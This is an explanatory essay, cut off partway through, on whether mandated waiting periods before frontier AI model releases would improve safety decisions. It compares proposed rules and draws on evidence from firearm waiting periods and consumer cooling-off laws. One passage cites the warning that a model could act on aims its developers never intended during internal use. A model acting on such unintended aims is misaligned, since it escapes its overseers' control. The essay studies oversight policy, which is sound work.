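# Would mandated waiting periods between frontier model releases improve safety decisions?

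## What a waiting period between model releases would be

A waiting period is a legally fixed minimum time that must pass before someone may take a particular action, regardless of what anyone learns in the meantime. Some American states impose one on gun buyers, who collect the weapon several days after paying for it. Researchers and AI developers have proposed waiting periods for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. After finishing a model, a company would have to wait for a set period, such as ten days, ninety days or nine months, before selling or using it.

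A waiting period is meant to help companies and governments make better decisions about safety, but they might just make the same decisions later. The result depends a good deal on the kind of rule, and people who argue about waiting periods often have different rules in mind.

They also disagree about which models a rule should cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. California's SB 53 combines a higher compute threshold, 10^26, with annual developer revenue of more than $500 million, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay on release policy. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes measuring ability instead in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wants a standards body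 to choose a set of benchmarks and keep updating them, and any model above the thresholds would count as frontier.

The subject became more prominent in 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI on June 1, a day before OpenAI published its own blueprint. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explicitly discussed waiting periods in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which asked for legislation that would include a "speed limit" on using AI models to improve their successors. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

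### From training to release

Building a frontier model starts with pre-training. The developer feeds an enormous quantity of text and other data through a network and adjusts its numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. In post-training, the developer trains the same network further to follow instructions, use tools and decline certain requests. Engineers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which testers can start testing before the final version exists.

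OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates the timing of pre-release testing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received a first checkpoint on July 10, 2025, and shared preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7. These dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and then spot-checked, so any single entry may be wrong.

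A developer's own staff can have a model long before customers do. In internal deployment, the company that made the model uses it for real work, including research on the next model. Some models then go through a limited release to a chosen group of outside organisations. Public release comes last, when the developer makes the model available to general customers or publishes its weights so that anyone can run it.

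These stages were clearly separated in time for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic began using a first version internally on February 24, 2026. According to the newsletter AI Central, Anthropic announced the model in April and gave a limited group of organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The public still didn't have access four months after internal use began.

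METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why the stages before public release matter to people outside the company. Employees could misuse a model, or the model could act on aims its developers never intended, before the public has any access to it. Even a model that nobody uses is a risk if thieves can copy its weights. A rule that delays only the public release does not reduce these risks.

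A waiting period could apply at several points. It could delay the start of a training run or the first internal use of a checkpoint. It could let staff use a new model for most purposes but not for research on the next one. It could also delay a finished model's public release, which is probably what most people picture, or set a minimum time between public releases.

These places are easy to mix up, even for people who cover the field. Anthropic's announcement of November 30 also contained a six-week delay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the delay applied to the public release of the company's latest model. BNN Bloomberg, carrying a Reuters report, said it applied to the pre-training of the next model, which would begin in January instead of November. The Reuters version fits Amodei's words better, because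 he describes the pause in releases separately and says it will last until Anthropic has improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, rather than for a fixed time.

### Five kinds of rule

A legislature that wants developers to take more time could write at least five different rules, only some of which would impose a waiting period.

A *release interval* starts at the developer's previous release. With a six-month interval, a company that released a model on March 1 could not release its next before September 1, however harmless the new one looked. A *pre-release hold* starts when the developer registers a finished model or hands it over for testing. Under a 30-day hold, a company could release as often as it liked, as long as it held each model for 30 days first. Both are true waiting periods because they set a minimum wait that applies whatever the testers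 find.

A *review clock* limits how many days a reviewer may take, as in merger control. If the reviewer finishes on day three, the release can go ahead that day. People confuse a review clock with a hold because both specify a number of days.

An *approval gate* forbids release until the model passes a test or an authority gives permission, however long that takes. AI Central reports that in the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, compared the vetting of AI models to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs, so he seems to have had a gate in mind. Developers sometimes set gates for themselves. OpenAI's safety framework calls for a halt to development if a model reaches a "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* argues that OpenAI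 never published the standard those safeguards must meet, so outsiders learn nothing from hearing that the company has met it.

Finally, an *open-ended moratorium* stops an activity for everyone, with no date set for resuming it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists a mandatory pause on improving frontier models among its options for American regulation, as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Lifland (2026), a member of the group, goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei favours a waiting period but thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

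The rules differ in their default at expiry, which is what happens if the time runs out and nobody has decided anything. The act stays forbidden under a moratorium or a gate, but can go ahead under either of the true waiting periods. A waiting period therefore cannot by itself stop a dangerous release. When it ends, the decision returns to whoever had it at the start, usually the developer, so the wait can only do good if they now decide differently or someone else has stepped in.

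### Five proposals

The proposals on offer tend to mix these types.

*Rolling thresholds for AGI scaling regulation*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, would put every frontier developer on one yearly schedule. In Europe, an appendix to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations of models with systemic risk. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an outside review of up to 30 days. In November, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a hold on deployment inside the company. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the longest of these waits, nine months.

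| Proposal | What starts the clock | What the rule blocks | Who enforces it | When the time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rolling thresholds* | The calendar: training from January 1, submission by June 30 | Training above the year's size limit; sale before December 31 | A regulator that controls access to the market | Models that passed go on sale; the rest stay off the market |
| EU Code, 20 business days | The start of an evaluation | Nothing by itself | The developers that signed, which report to the EU's AI Office | The developer judges the risk and decides |
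| Hassabis | Handover to a standards body, up to 30 days before release | At first nothing; later, deployment in the US without a pass | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | At first the developer may release; later, only with a pass |
| annawang | Filing of a checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor | Internal use beyond safety testing | The auditor, under a minimum set by law | Internal use may begin |
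| AI Futures Project | The end of the model's training | Use of the model for AI research | The US government, through auditors | Research use may begin |

annawang's is the cleanest waiting period of the five. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to surface, for instance when many copies work together or when a task runs for a long time. The developer sends the auditor a hash of the checkpoint, a short code computed from the exact weights. If the weights change, so does the code, and the auditor can tell whether the model that staff eventually use is the one that sat out the wait. In an emergency the auditor could let the company use one named checkpoint early, say to counter another model that is already doing damage.

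In that proposal, annawang considered also stopping training of the next checkpoint, but decided against it. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each submission stopped the training run. Better algorithms would also accumulate during the stoppage and produce a larger jump in capability once training resumed. The hold therefore restricts use of the submitted checkpoint but lets the developer keep training, so the frontier continues to advance.

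The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule is also a true waiting period, but it doesn't delay release. Companies could sell a new model on the day they finished it, but they couldn't use it to do or assist with AI research until nine months after its training ended. This would tend to reverse the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the models a company uses itself and those the public can use. Auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and judge whether that amounts to AI research. The group thinks this is feasible after some trial and error, and would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring if companies can't exploit them.

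Several people have since proposed variations. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also bar a new model from work on its successors, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, likes the idea but would start the wait at public release, so that ordinary users have a model for at least 90 days before it helps build the next one. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would drop the number of days and let companies use only publicly released models in their research, which is a condition rather than a waiting period. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, distinguish a lag, where the permitted model is always a set number of months old, from a freeze, where the limit is a fixed level of capability. Only the lag is a waiting period, because under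 a freeze a model above the limit doesn't become usable by getting older.

The yearly plan contains a waiting period inside an approval gate. Each January the regulator would raise the permitted size of training runs. It would treat all models submitted by June 30 as simultaneous, test them for up to six months, and let those that passed go on sale on December 31. A company would gain nothing by finishing in February, so it would have no reason to cut corners to be first. Outside researchers would then have a year with the approved models to develop better tests. This schedule works like a release interval for the whole industry. But a model that fails can't go on sale, and if every model fails, the regulator also delays the next increase in size. One commenter on the plan expects the regulator to end up imposing an unlimited pause, because near superintelligence every model will look at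 least somewhat dangerous. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to the approval gate, not the waiting period. Under the plan, rules lapse for models two or three generations behind the frontier, so the worst case is a long delay.

Hassabis proposes a time-limited review of frontier models that would later become a condition of release. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* also gives "up to 30 days", but Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, writes that developers would submit models at least 30 days before release. A 30-day minimum would keep even a harmless model off the market for a month, whereas a 30-day maximum would allow a review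 that lasts a weekend. Hassabis himself wrote "up to", so his plan contains no waiting period in either phase. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, wanted a precise roadmap from the voluntary phase to the mandatory one, and Hassabis gives no date for that change.

The EU provision isn't a waiting period either, though it is closer to one than it looks. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the safety chapter. A company that signs must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks before placing it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The 20 business days are the time a proper evaluation should take. If a developer evaluates a near-final checkpoint while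 other work continues, the 20 days can pass without delaying the release. METR's active work on GPT-5 took three weeks, and miclchen found no documented access window longer than that among recent models. A law that forbade release until 20 business days after a tester received the final model would be a pre-release hold, but the Code doesn't require this.

The internal hold and the nine-month lag are themselves waiting periods, the yearly plan includes one, and the other two proposals have none. None of the five is the simplest rule, a fixed gap between one company's public release and its next.

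### What would count as a better decision

Advocates of longer waits often want to slow AI development as a whole rather than improve decisions, and they measure success by the months of delay. Lifland estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They explain that the effect is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other, and any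 errors in the model would affect both.

An extra four months might be worth having, because people could use the time to secure data centres, pass laws or negotiate. But that benefit comes from the delay itself, and would exist even if every company made the same release decisions it would have made without the wait.

A waiting period improves a safety decision only if what people think or learn during the wait changes the decision. The developer or the government might refuse a release it would otherwise have allowed, narrow the release, for instance to a group of vetted organisations, or release the model to everyone with safeguards it would otherwise have lacked. If a company had always planned to add a filter in week three, the filter doesn't count as an improvement caused by a four-week hold.

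Anthropic announced two decisions of roughly this sort in November 2026. Amodei writes that the company paused general releases after finding its misuse classifiers below the standard that more capable models require. It also delayed the full internal deployment of one model, limiting its use while staff continued testing it and strengthened their monitoring. Both are clearly changed decisions, but they are weak evidence for waiting periods because, in the classifier case, the finding prompted the delay. Under a mandated waiting period, the delay would come first and might not lead to a finding.

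A waiting period can also change a decision for the worse. Testers raise false alarms, and a company might hold back a useful, harmless model because of one. If the wait turns up nothing and the developer releases the model as planned, the decision has improved in one sense, because the developer runs less risk of being wrong without knowing it. But the public gets the same model with the same safeguards, only later. More time for tests can improve safety only if some possible result would change what the developer does, or if another party with the power to intervene sees the results.

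### The argument for waiting

With that in hand, the case for a mandatory wait comes down to five premises.

1. Developers and governments now make release decisions too early, before they have done the thinking or seen the evidence that the decision calls for.
2. A compelled wait adds thought or evidence that would not otherwise have been there in time.
3. The added thought or evidence changes what they decide.
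4. The risk does not simply move elsewhere.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

None of these is obviously false. None is obviously true either, and the argument needs all of them.

Hassabis asserts something close to the first premise when he writes that progress at the frontier is outpacing our understanding of the technology. But poor understanding doesn't show that decisions come too early, because a company might understand its model no better after another month. Supporting the premise requires cases in which a company released a model before learning relevant facts it could have learned by waiting.

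The second premise covers two different mechanisms. One is cooling off, in which a momentary intention fades while a person is made to wait. This is how a delay is supposed to work on somebody who wants a gun in a moment of rage or despair, and it requires no new facts. The other is information accrual, in which evidence that could change the decision builds up during the wait. Drug trials depend on it, since some side effects take months to appear. A frontier AI release follows months of planning by hundreds of people, so it's hard to see what sudden impulse would fade during a wait, although the pressure of a rival's launch may come close. If the wait is meant to work through information, somebody has to produce that information, because a model left untouched on a server for 30 days yields no new evidence.

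Even good evidence may not change the decision. By the end of the wait, a company may have promised customers a release date and investors a quarter's revenue, and it may come to treat the period as a delay to sit through before release. BNN Bloomberg interprets the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 its chief executive recommends as a sign of the need to keep pace with competitors. If that reading is right, Anthropic felt some of this pressure itself. The third premise is more plausible where the developer has said in advance which results would stop a release, or where a regulator can act on them.

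The fourth premise fails if a rule delays the visible step but not a more dangerous one. *Beware delaying public deployment* makes this objection to holds on public release. During a hold, the company can keep using the model internally to build a stronger one, and the essay argues that the decisive mistakes would occur in that internal work. It tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless development and internal deployment also slow down. The objection is much weaker against annawang's hold or the nine-month lag, which restrict the company's own use. Those rules have other gaps, such as developers outside the law's reach.

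As for the fifth, the sum is simple to write down, though most of the quantities in it are unknown. Let *p* be the chance that a wait changes a given release decision for the better, *B* the harm avoided when it does, *M* the average harm that the wait moves elsewhere, and *C* the average cost of holding a model back, including the cost of false alarms. The wait is worth imposing if

*p* × *B* > *M* + *C*.

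The first three premises are about *p*, and the fourth is about *M*. A waiting period causes losses for every model the rule covers but helps only when it changes a decision. If that happened with one model in twenty, the harm avoided in that case would have to outweigh the losses from all twenty waits, plus any risk they had shifted elsewhere. That is possible when *B* might be a biological attack. But even a large *B* can't justify a wait during which nobody tests anything, because *p* is then close to zero.

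## Cooling off: what firearm waiting periods show

Firearm waiting periods are the best place to look for evidence on cooling off. American states have adopted and repealed them for decades, and official records cover nearly every death in the country, so researchers can compare deaths with and without a waiting period.

The wait for a handgun is usually between two and seven days. Giffords, a gun control advocacy group, counts thirteen states and the District of Columbia that require a wait for at least some guns. Other states make buyers get a licence first, which often delays the purchase too.

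The federal wait began for a more bureaucratic reason: the Brady Act, which took effect in February 1994, gave local police five business days to check a handgun buyer's record. That provision ended in November 1998, when a computer system made the check almost instant, and many states dropped their waits too. In the states that kept one, the main remaining argument for it is the delay's effect on the buyer.

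*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) cites a finding that domestic violence rises by 10% after the local football team loses a game it was expected to win. That kind of anger probably fades within a week, so a waiting period could outlast it. A delay might also work because the opportunity passes, or because someone who wants a gun tonight doesn't bother to order one they can't have for several days.

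### How many intentions outlast a wait

A simple model makes the idea precise. Suppose that harmful intentions end at a constant rate, so that one formed two days ago is as likely to end today as one formed this morning. If they last *m* days on average, the share that remains after a wait of *T* days is

exp(−*T*/*m*).

If intentions last two days on average, exp(−1.5), or 22%, of them remain after a three-day wait, so the wait outlasts 78%. If they last two years (730 days) on average, exp(−0.041), or 96%, remain after a 30-day wait. The second wait is ten times as long but does almost nothing, because the effect depends on the length of the wait relative to how long the intentions last.

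Real intentions vary too much for a single average. *The characteristics of the suicide attempter according to the onset time* sorted 2,274 patients by the time between their first suicidal thoughts and their attempt. For 1,358 of them it was the same day, for 492 it was two to seven days, and for 424 it was longer. About 40% therefore took more than a day. A model with one average would need *m* to be roughly 1.1 days to match that, and would then predict that only 0.2% took more than a week. The real share was 19%. (The sample leaves out everyone whose thoughts faded before they acted, so it can't give *m* directly.)

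A mixture of brief and lasting intentions fits better. If half of the intentions last two days on average and the other half two years, a three-day wait removes 39% of them and a 30-day wait removes 52%. Lengthening a wait therefore adds little once the brief intentions have gone.

Researchers disagree about how many suicide deaths follow brief intentions. *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide*, a review, holds that people who die by suicide have typically planned it for weeks, months or years, and that impulsive attempts are less lethal. If so, a wait of a few days would affect a smaller share of deaths than of attempts. But guns may be an exception, because around 90% of suicide attempts with a firearm are fatal, a much higher share than for other methods, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*. Someone who makes an impulsive attempt with a newly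 bought gun is therefore likely to die, even if they would have survived an attempt by another method.

### What happened when the laws changed

Most of the evidence comes from difference-in-differences studies. Researchers take the change in deaths in states that adopted a waiting period and subtract the change over the same years in states that didn't. This works if deaths in the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the law, which nobody can observe.

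Luca and colleagues studied every change in state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. Gun homicides fell by about 17% where a state had a waiting period. Homicides by other means showed no significant change, as one would expect if the waiting periods caused the drop. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11%, depending on the control variables.

States may pass such laws just after a bad year for violence, which could distort the results. The Brady Act helps address this problem because Congress imposed the wait on 19 states that had no equivalent. Luca and colleagues looked separately at 1990 to 1998 and again found 17% fewer gun homicides, along with 6% fewer gun suicides. Those years also fall within the longer period, so the two results are not fully independent. Ludwig and Cook studied the same law in 2000 and found no clear effect on violence. Luca and colleagues attribute the difference to errors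 in how the earlier study classified states, and they reclassified 16 states.

Later studies of suicide use county rather than state data. In *Do Gun‐Purchase Waiting Periods Save Lives?* (2025), Arnold and Priestley examined county deaths from 1991 to 2019 and found that gun suicides were about 5% lower under a waiting period and all suicides about 2% lower. In *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (2026), Hadah, Compta and Saffouri used data going back to 1959 to compare ten states that adopted a waiting period with 13 that never had one. They estimated a 12% fall in gun suicides and found no general shift to other methods. In a separate comparison, gun suicides rose by 4.5% in states that repealed their waiting periods.

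The evidence on homicide is more divided. Edwards and colleagues studied 1990 to 2013 and found fewer gun suicides but no effect on homicide, according to UAB's *Study shows that gun purchase delays can reduce suicide rates*, a university news report. Their explanation, quoted in Guns & Ammo (2020), is that many killers steal their guns or get them through private contacts, so a delay at the shop doesn't affect them.

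*Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2018) avoids the problem of when states pass laws by comparing states whose laws were already in place. After the 2012 presidential election and the Sandy Hook school shooting, Americans rushed to buy guns, partly because they feared new restrictions. During this six-month rush, handgun sales were 14% lower, relative to normal, in states that already delayed purchases than in states that didn't. Homicide rates were 3% lower, entirely because there were fewer gun homicides. Most of the extra killings of women in states without delays happened at home and grew out of an argument.

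This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, because Koenig and Schindler measured purchases as well as deaths. Judging by Google searches, people in the delay states seem to have been about as interested in buying guns, but they bought fewer, even when the delay was short. A few days' wait wouldn't put off a buyer with a settled plan, so many of the lost sales were probably impulse purchases.

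### How reviewers have rated the evidence

Reviewers have become more favourable to waiting periods as studies have accumulated. In 2005 Hahn and colleagues reviewed seven studies and found the results inconsistent or statistically insignificant. An expert panel judged the evidence insufficient, according to Public Health Law Research. *The Science of Gun Policy* (Morral, Ramchand and colleagues, 2018), the first in a series of reviews by the research organisation RAND, didn't mention any effect of waiting periods in its main conclusions.

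Two years later, RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) reported moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. "Moderate" is the second-highest rating on RAND's scale, according to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows and Supports Laws* (2023).

The fifth and last scheduled edition, published in January 2026, draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first (RAND, 2026). *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that the edition found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and gun homicides. The evidence is rated stronger for total homicides than for gun homicides, which is odd because a wait can only act through guns. The most likely reason is that the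 ratings reflect the quantity and quality of the studies on each outcome, not the size of the effect.

*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, a recent overview of earlier reviews, is less positive. It describes a review of 27 firearm studies, which concluded that restrictions are associated with fewer suicides, but the effects in those studies were small and their methods had significant limitations.

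### Whether the wait is responsible

States rarely pass a waiting period alone. The Brady Act introduced background checks at the same time, and a check can prevent a death by stopping a dangerous person from buying a gun. Luca and colleagues could separate the two because some states had instant checks and therefore no wait. After they accounted for background checks, the wait still had its effect on homicide, while the checks had no clear effect. They also counted licensing systems as waits, which makes the result slightly harder to interpret, but controlling separately for handgun permits barely changed it.

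Schell, Smart and colleagues at RAND dealt with the bundling problem more fully in *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) by estimating the effects of ten gun policies together. They used deaths from 1979 to 2019 and looked at the first five years after each law. For waiting periods, they estimated a 2% fall in gun suicides, with a 95% interval from a 9% fall to a 6% rise. The estimate for gun homicides was a 1% fall, with an interval from a 13% fall to a 14% rise. The 17% fall estimated by Luca and colleagues lies outside that interval.

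The same team estimated a 5% fall in all gun deaths, larger than its estimate for either suicide or homicide, even though those two make up nearly all gun deaths. The three estimates come from separate models, and the mismatch is a sign of how noisy they are. The team was much more confident in its estimate for the whole package of laws, which associated the most restrictive combination with 20% fewer gun deaths than the most permissive one. It is unclear how much of that difference is due to the waiting period.

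The choice of statistical model matters even within one dataset. Luca and colleagues repeated their analysis with a separate trend for each state, in case violence was already falling faster in the states that adopted waiting periods. The table shows their estimates with the full set of control variables, converted to percentages. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Deaths | 1977–2014 | 1977–2014, with state trends | Brady years, 1990–1998 |
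|---|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides | −17%* | −12%* | −17%* |
| Gun suicides | −7%* | −1% | −6%* |
| Suicides by other means | −1% | +5% | +2% |
| All suicides | −2%* | +2% | −4% |

The fall in gun homicides becomes smaller but remains. The fall in gun suicides nearly disappears, and suicides by other means rise. So this study supports an effect on homicide but provides only weak evidence of one on suicide, whereas Edwards and colleagues found the reverse. Someone who read only one of the two studies would come away with a confident and probably mistaken view.

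The 12% estimate from Hadah and colleagues also deserves some suspicion. In states that repealed their waits, non-gun suicides rose by 12.6%, almost three times the rise in gun suicides. A waiting period can't explain that, so something else must have been changing there. Hadah and colleagues acknowledge that other policies or social changes may account for part of their results.

Hadah and colleagues report stranger figures for subgroups. They estimate that gun suicides fell by 14.4 per 100,000 among white people, or 37%, which implies a starting rate of about 39 per 100,000. The overall fall of 0.92, or 12%, implies a starting rate of under 8. It is hard to see how a group that makes up most of the population could have a rate five times the average. They advise caution about the size of the subgroup effects.

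Wisconsin abolished its 48-hour wait for handguns in June 2015. Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, compared states with weighted averages of other states and estimated that the repeal raised handgun suicides by about 30% over the next four years. The p-value was 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Wisconsin's handgun suicide rate was already rising before the repeal and was often higher than in any of the eight comparison states, so no average of them could match it well. Most of the estimate therefore comes from comparing other states with averages that include Wisconsin. The paper's breakdown of the estimate also includes Indiana and Mississippi, which aren't on its list of comparison states. Illinois and Minnesota are on the list, so this may just be a labelling error.

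Researchers have only fifty states and few changes in the law to study, so they won't settle this kind of disagreement soon. Waiting periods probably reduce gun suicides by a few percent. They may also reduce gun homicides, but the estimates range from no effect to a 17% reduction, and the higher ones depend heavily on how researchers classify the states.

### People who already own a gun

NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, points out that most gun owners have more than one gun, and argues that a waiting period can't affect someone who is buying another. Hadah and colleagues reply that a person in crisis may want the particular weapon they are buying. That seems a weak answer when the person has another gun at home, and the objection is mostly right for people who already own one.

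It limits the size of the effect, however, rather than showing that there is none. Let *n* be the share of gun deaths in which the person would have used a gun that the wait kept from them, and *s* the share of those people who would quickly get a gun some other way. Then the proportion of gun deaths that the wait prevents is roughly

*n* × (1 − exp(−*T*/*m*)) × (1 − *s*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *n* is 8%, that the wait outlasts 78% of intentions, as in the three-day example, and that a fifth of people find another gun. The result is 5%, the same as Arnold and Priestley's figure for gun suicides. A wait can work on most of the people it reaches and still have a small effect on the total because it reaches few people.

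The timing of deaths suggests that *n* is small. *Handgun purchasing characteristics and firearm suicide risk* followed handgun buyers in two age groups. Among those who later died by firearm suicide, the median time from purchase to death was 1.5 years in the younger group and 2.3 years in the older. Only a quarter of these deaths in the younger group occurred within about four months of purchase. A seven-day wait would have ended long before most of the deaths in either group.

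A wait can prevent deaths years later only by stopping the purchase altogether. Someone who gives up on an impulse purchase has no gun at home during a later crisis or argument. Koenig and Schindler's 14% gap in sales makes this plausible, and abandoned purchases might explain how a delay of a few days could reduce homicides, most of which don't happen in the week after a purchase.

### Deaths prevented or postponed

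A delay might only postpone deaths. If a five-day wait did only that, deaths that would have occurred in the last five days of each year would occur in the next year instead. The first year's total would be about 1.4% lower, but later totals wouldn't change, because each year would gain as many postponed deaths as it lost.

Luca and colleagues found that gun homicides were still about 17% lower, and gun suicides about 7% lower, four or more years after a state adopted a waiting period. The waiting period may not have caused these declines, for the reasons above, but merely postponing deaths by a few days can't have produced them.

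People might also turn to another method, so the right test is whether suicides of all kinds fall. Guns account for about half of American suicides, so a 5% fall in gun suicides should reduce the total by about 2.5% if nobody switches. Arnold and Priestley found a fall of about 2%, which is consistent with a little switching. In the model with state trends, however, other suicides rise by 5%, which Luca and colleagues say would offset any fall in gun suicides.

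### Close to a state without a wait

Arnold and Priestley also measured how far each county was from the nearest state without a waiting period. They found no statistically significant fall in suicides in counties within 50 miles of such a state. Counties farther away accounted for the reduction.

The obvious explanation is that people near the border can get a gun in the next state, although federal law requires them to buy handguns in their own state. They can still buy a rifle or shotgun across the border, or find a private seller. Giffords notes that private buyers can take a gun home immediately unless state or local law says otherwise.

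If suicides had fallen because a state spent more on mental health or its economy did well for a decade, they should have fallen near its borders as well. An effect that fades where a substitute is close is therefore better evidence for the wait itself than another estimate of the statewide average. It isn't conclusive, because border counties may differ in other ways and a statistically insignificant result doesn't show that there was no effect.

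ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), a summary of the study, concludes that a regional or national waiting period would work better than differing state laws, because fewer counties would be near a state without one. It also follows that a national average understates the effect a waiting period can have when people cannot avoid it.

### Three conditions for cooling off

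This mechanism can work in fields other than guns if three conditions hold, and policymakers can check each condition before writing a rule.

1. **The motive is brief.** The intention must usually last for less time than the wait, or not much more. One check is to ask people when they first decided to act. Another is to count how many drop the plan when something delays them. If nearly everyone comes back on the last day and goes ahead, the wait isn't cooling anything. For AI, that means finding out whether companies ever abandon a planned release when they have to wait.

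2. **The act is irreversible.** A wait before the act is worth most when nobody can repair the harm afterwards, as with a death. If people can undo the act cheaply, it may be better to let them go ahead and give them time to change their minds. The check is how much of the harm would remain if someone reversed the decision a week later.

3. **There is no quick substitute.** People who want to act must not have another route that is faster than the wait and about as harmful. The check is to count the harm by every route, and to look hardest at the places where the rule is easiest to avoid. For guns, that means suicides by any method and counties near a state line. For AI, it means what developers do with a model while they can't release it.

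## Time to reconsider: what cooling-off rules in consumer contracts show

For decades, legislators have given buyers a few days to cancel purchases they may have made under pressure, and researchers have tried to count how many do. This research gives a measure of how often people drop a plan when they have time to think it over.

Cooling-off rules either give buyers a *right to cancel* after they sign or impose a *compelled pause* before there is a contract. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives people three days to cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers, and the EU gives them 14 days to withdraw from most purchases they make online or from a visiting seller. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires pauses before some sales. It makes car dealers wait two days before completing the sale of one kind of insurance, and it makes people buying crypto from a firm for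 the first time wait 24 hours.

The designs differ in what happens if the buyer does nothing. Under a right to cancel, the sale stands unless the buyer gives notice in time, so a buyer who has doubts but doesn't act has still bought the product. Under a compelled pause, there is no sale until the buyer goes ahead after the pause. Gun waiting periods fall in between, because the buyer has often paid but must still come back to collect the gun.

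In 1968 the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms at least three days before taking a security interest in someone's home. Negotiators from the House and Senate replaced this waiting period with a right to cancel within three business days afterwards. The change probably mattered, although Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, says the negotiators gave no reason for it and may not have thought it mattered much.

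### How often buyers cancel

Sovern, a law professor, studied whether buyers use the right. In 2010 his research assistants phoned 1,875 businesses that they thought had to offer it, most of them home improvement contractors. Two hundred agreed to answer questions, and 155 gave their customers written notice of the right. Of the 155, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. Only 3% put the figure at 10% or more.

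Some buyers may not have known they could cancel. Among sellers who gave only the written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller said the firm avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". Sellers chose whether to mention the right, so the two groups may differ in other ways. But ignorance can't be the only reason so few buyers cancelled, since 57% of the sellers who did tell their customers still reported a cancellation rate below 1%.

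Nine in ten of the businesses wouldn't answer the survey, and the ones with the worst sales tactics are probably among them. However, two surveys that the FTC sponsored in 1981 had similar results. One questioned more than 1,400 consumers, including hundreds who had bought something the rule covered, and none had used it to cancel. In the other, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days, including cancellations that didn't rely on the rule.

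Sovern finds it implausible that the threat of cancellation makes sellers behave better, because so few customers cancel that an unscrupulous seller has little to fear. Many companies also seem to have had nothing to change. Of the executives who knew how their company worked before the FTC's rule took effect in 1974, 81% said their company had already let customers cancel, and most of those companies had allowed more than three days.

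### Four explanations for the same number

Inertia is the simplest explanation. People tend to leave things as they are, and cancelling takes effort and perhaps an awkward conversation. When dissatisfied buyers in the 1981 survey explained why they had done nothing, 19% said that acting was too much trouble and 27% that they didn't want to offend the salesperson. There were only 28 dissatisfied buyers, so these percentages are rough. Buyers also seem to overestimate how likely they are to cancel later, which could make them less careful when they sign. Nearly a third of Sovern's sellers thought the right to cancel made people more willing to buy.

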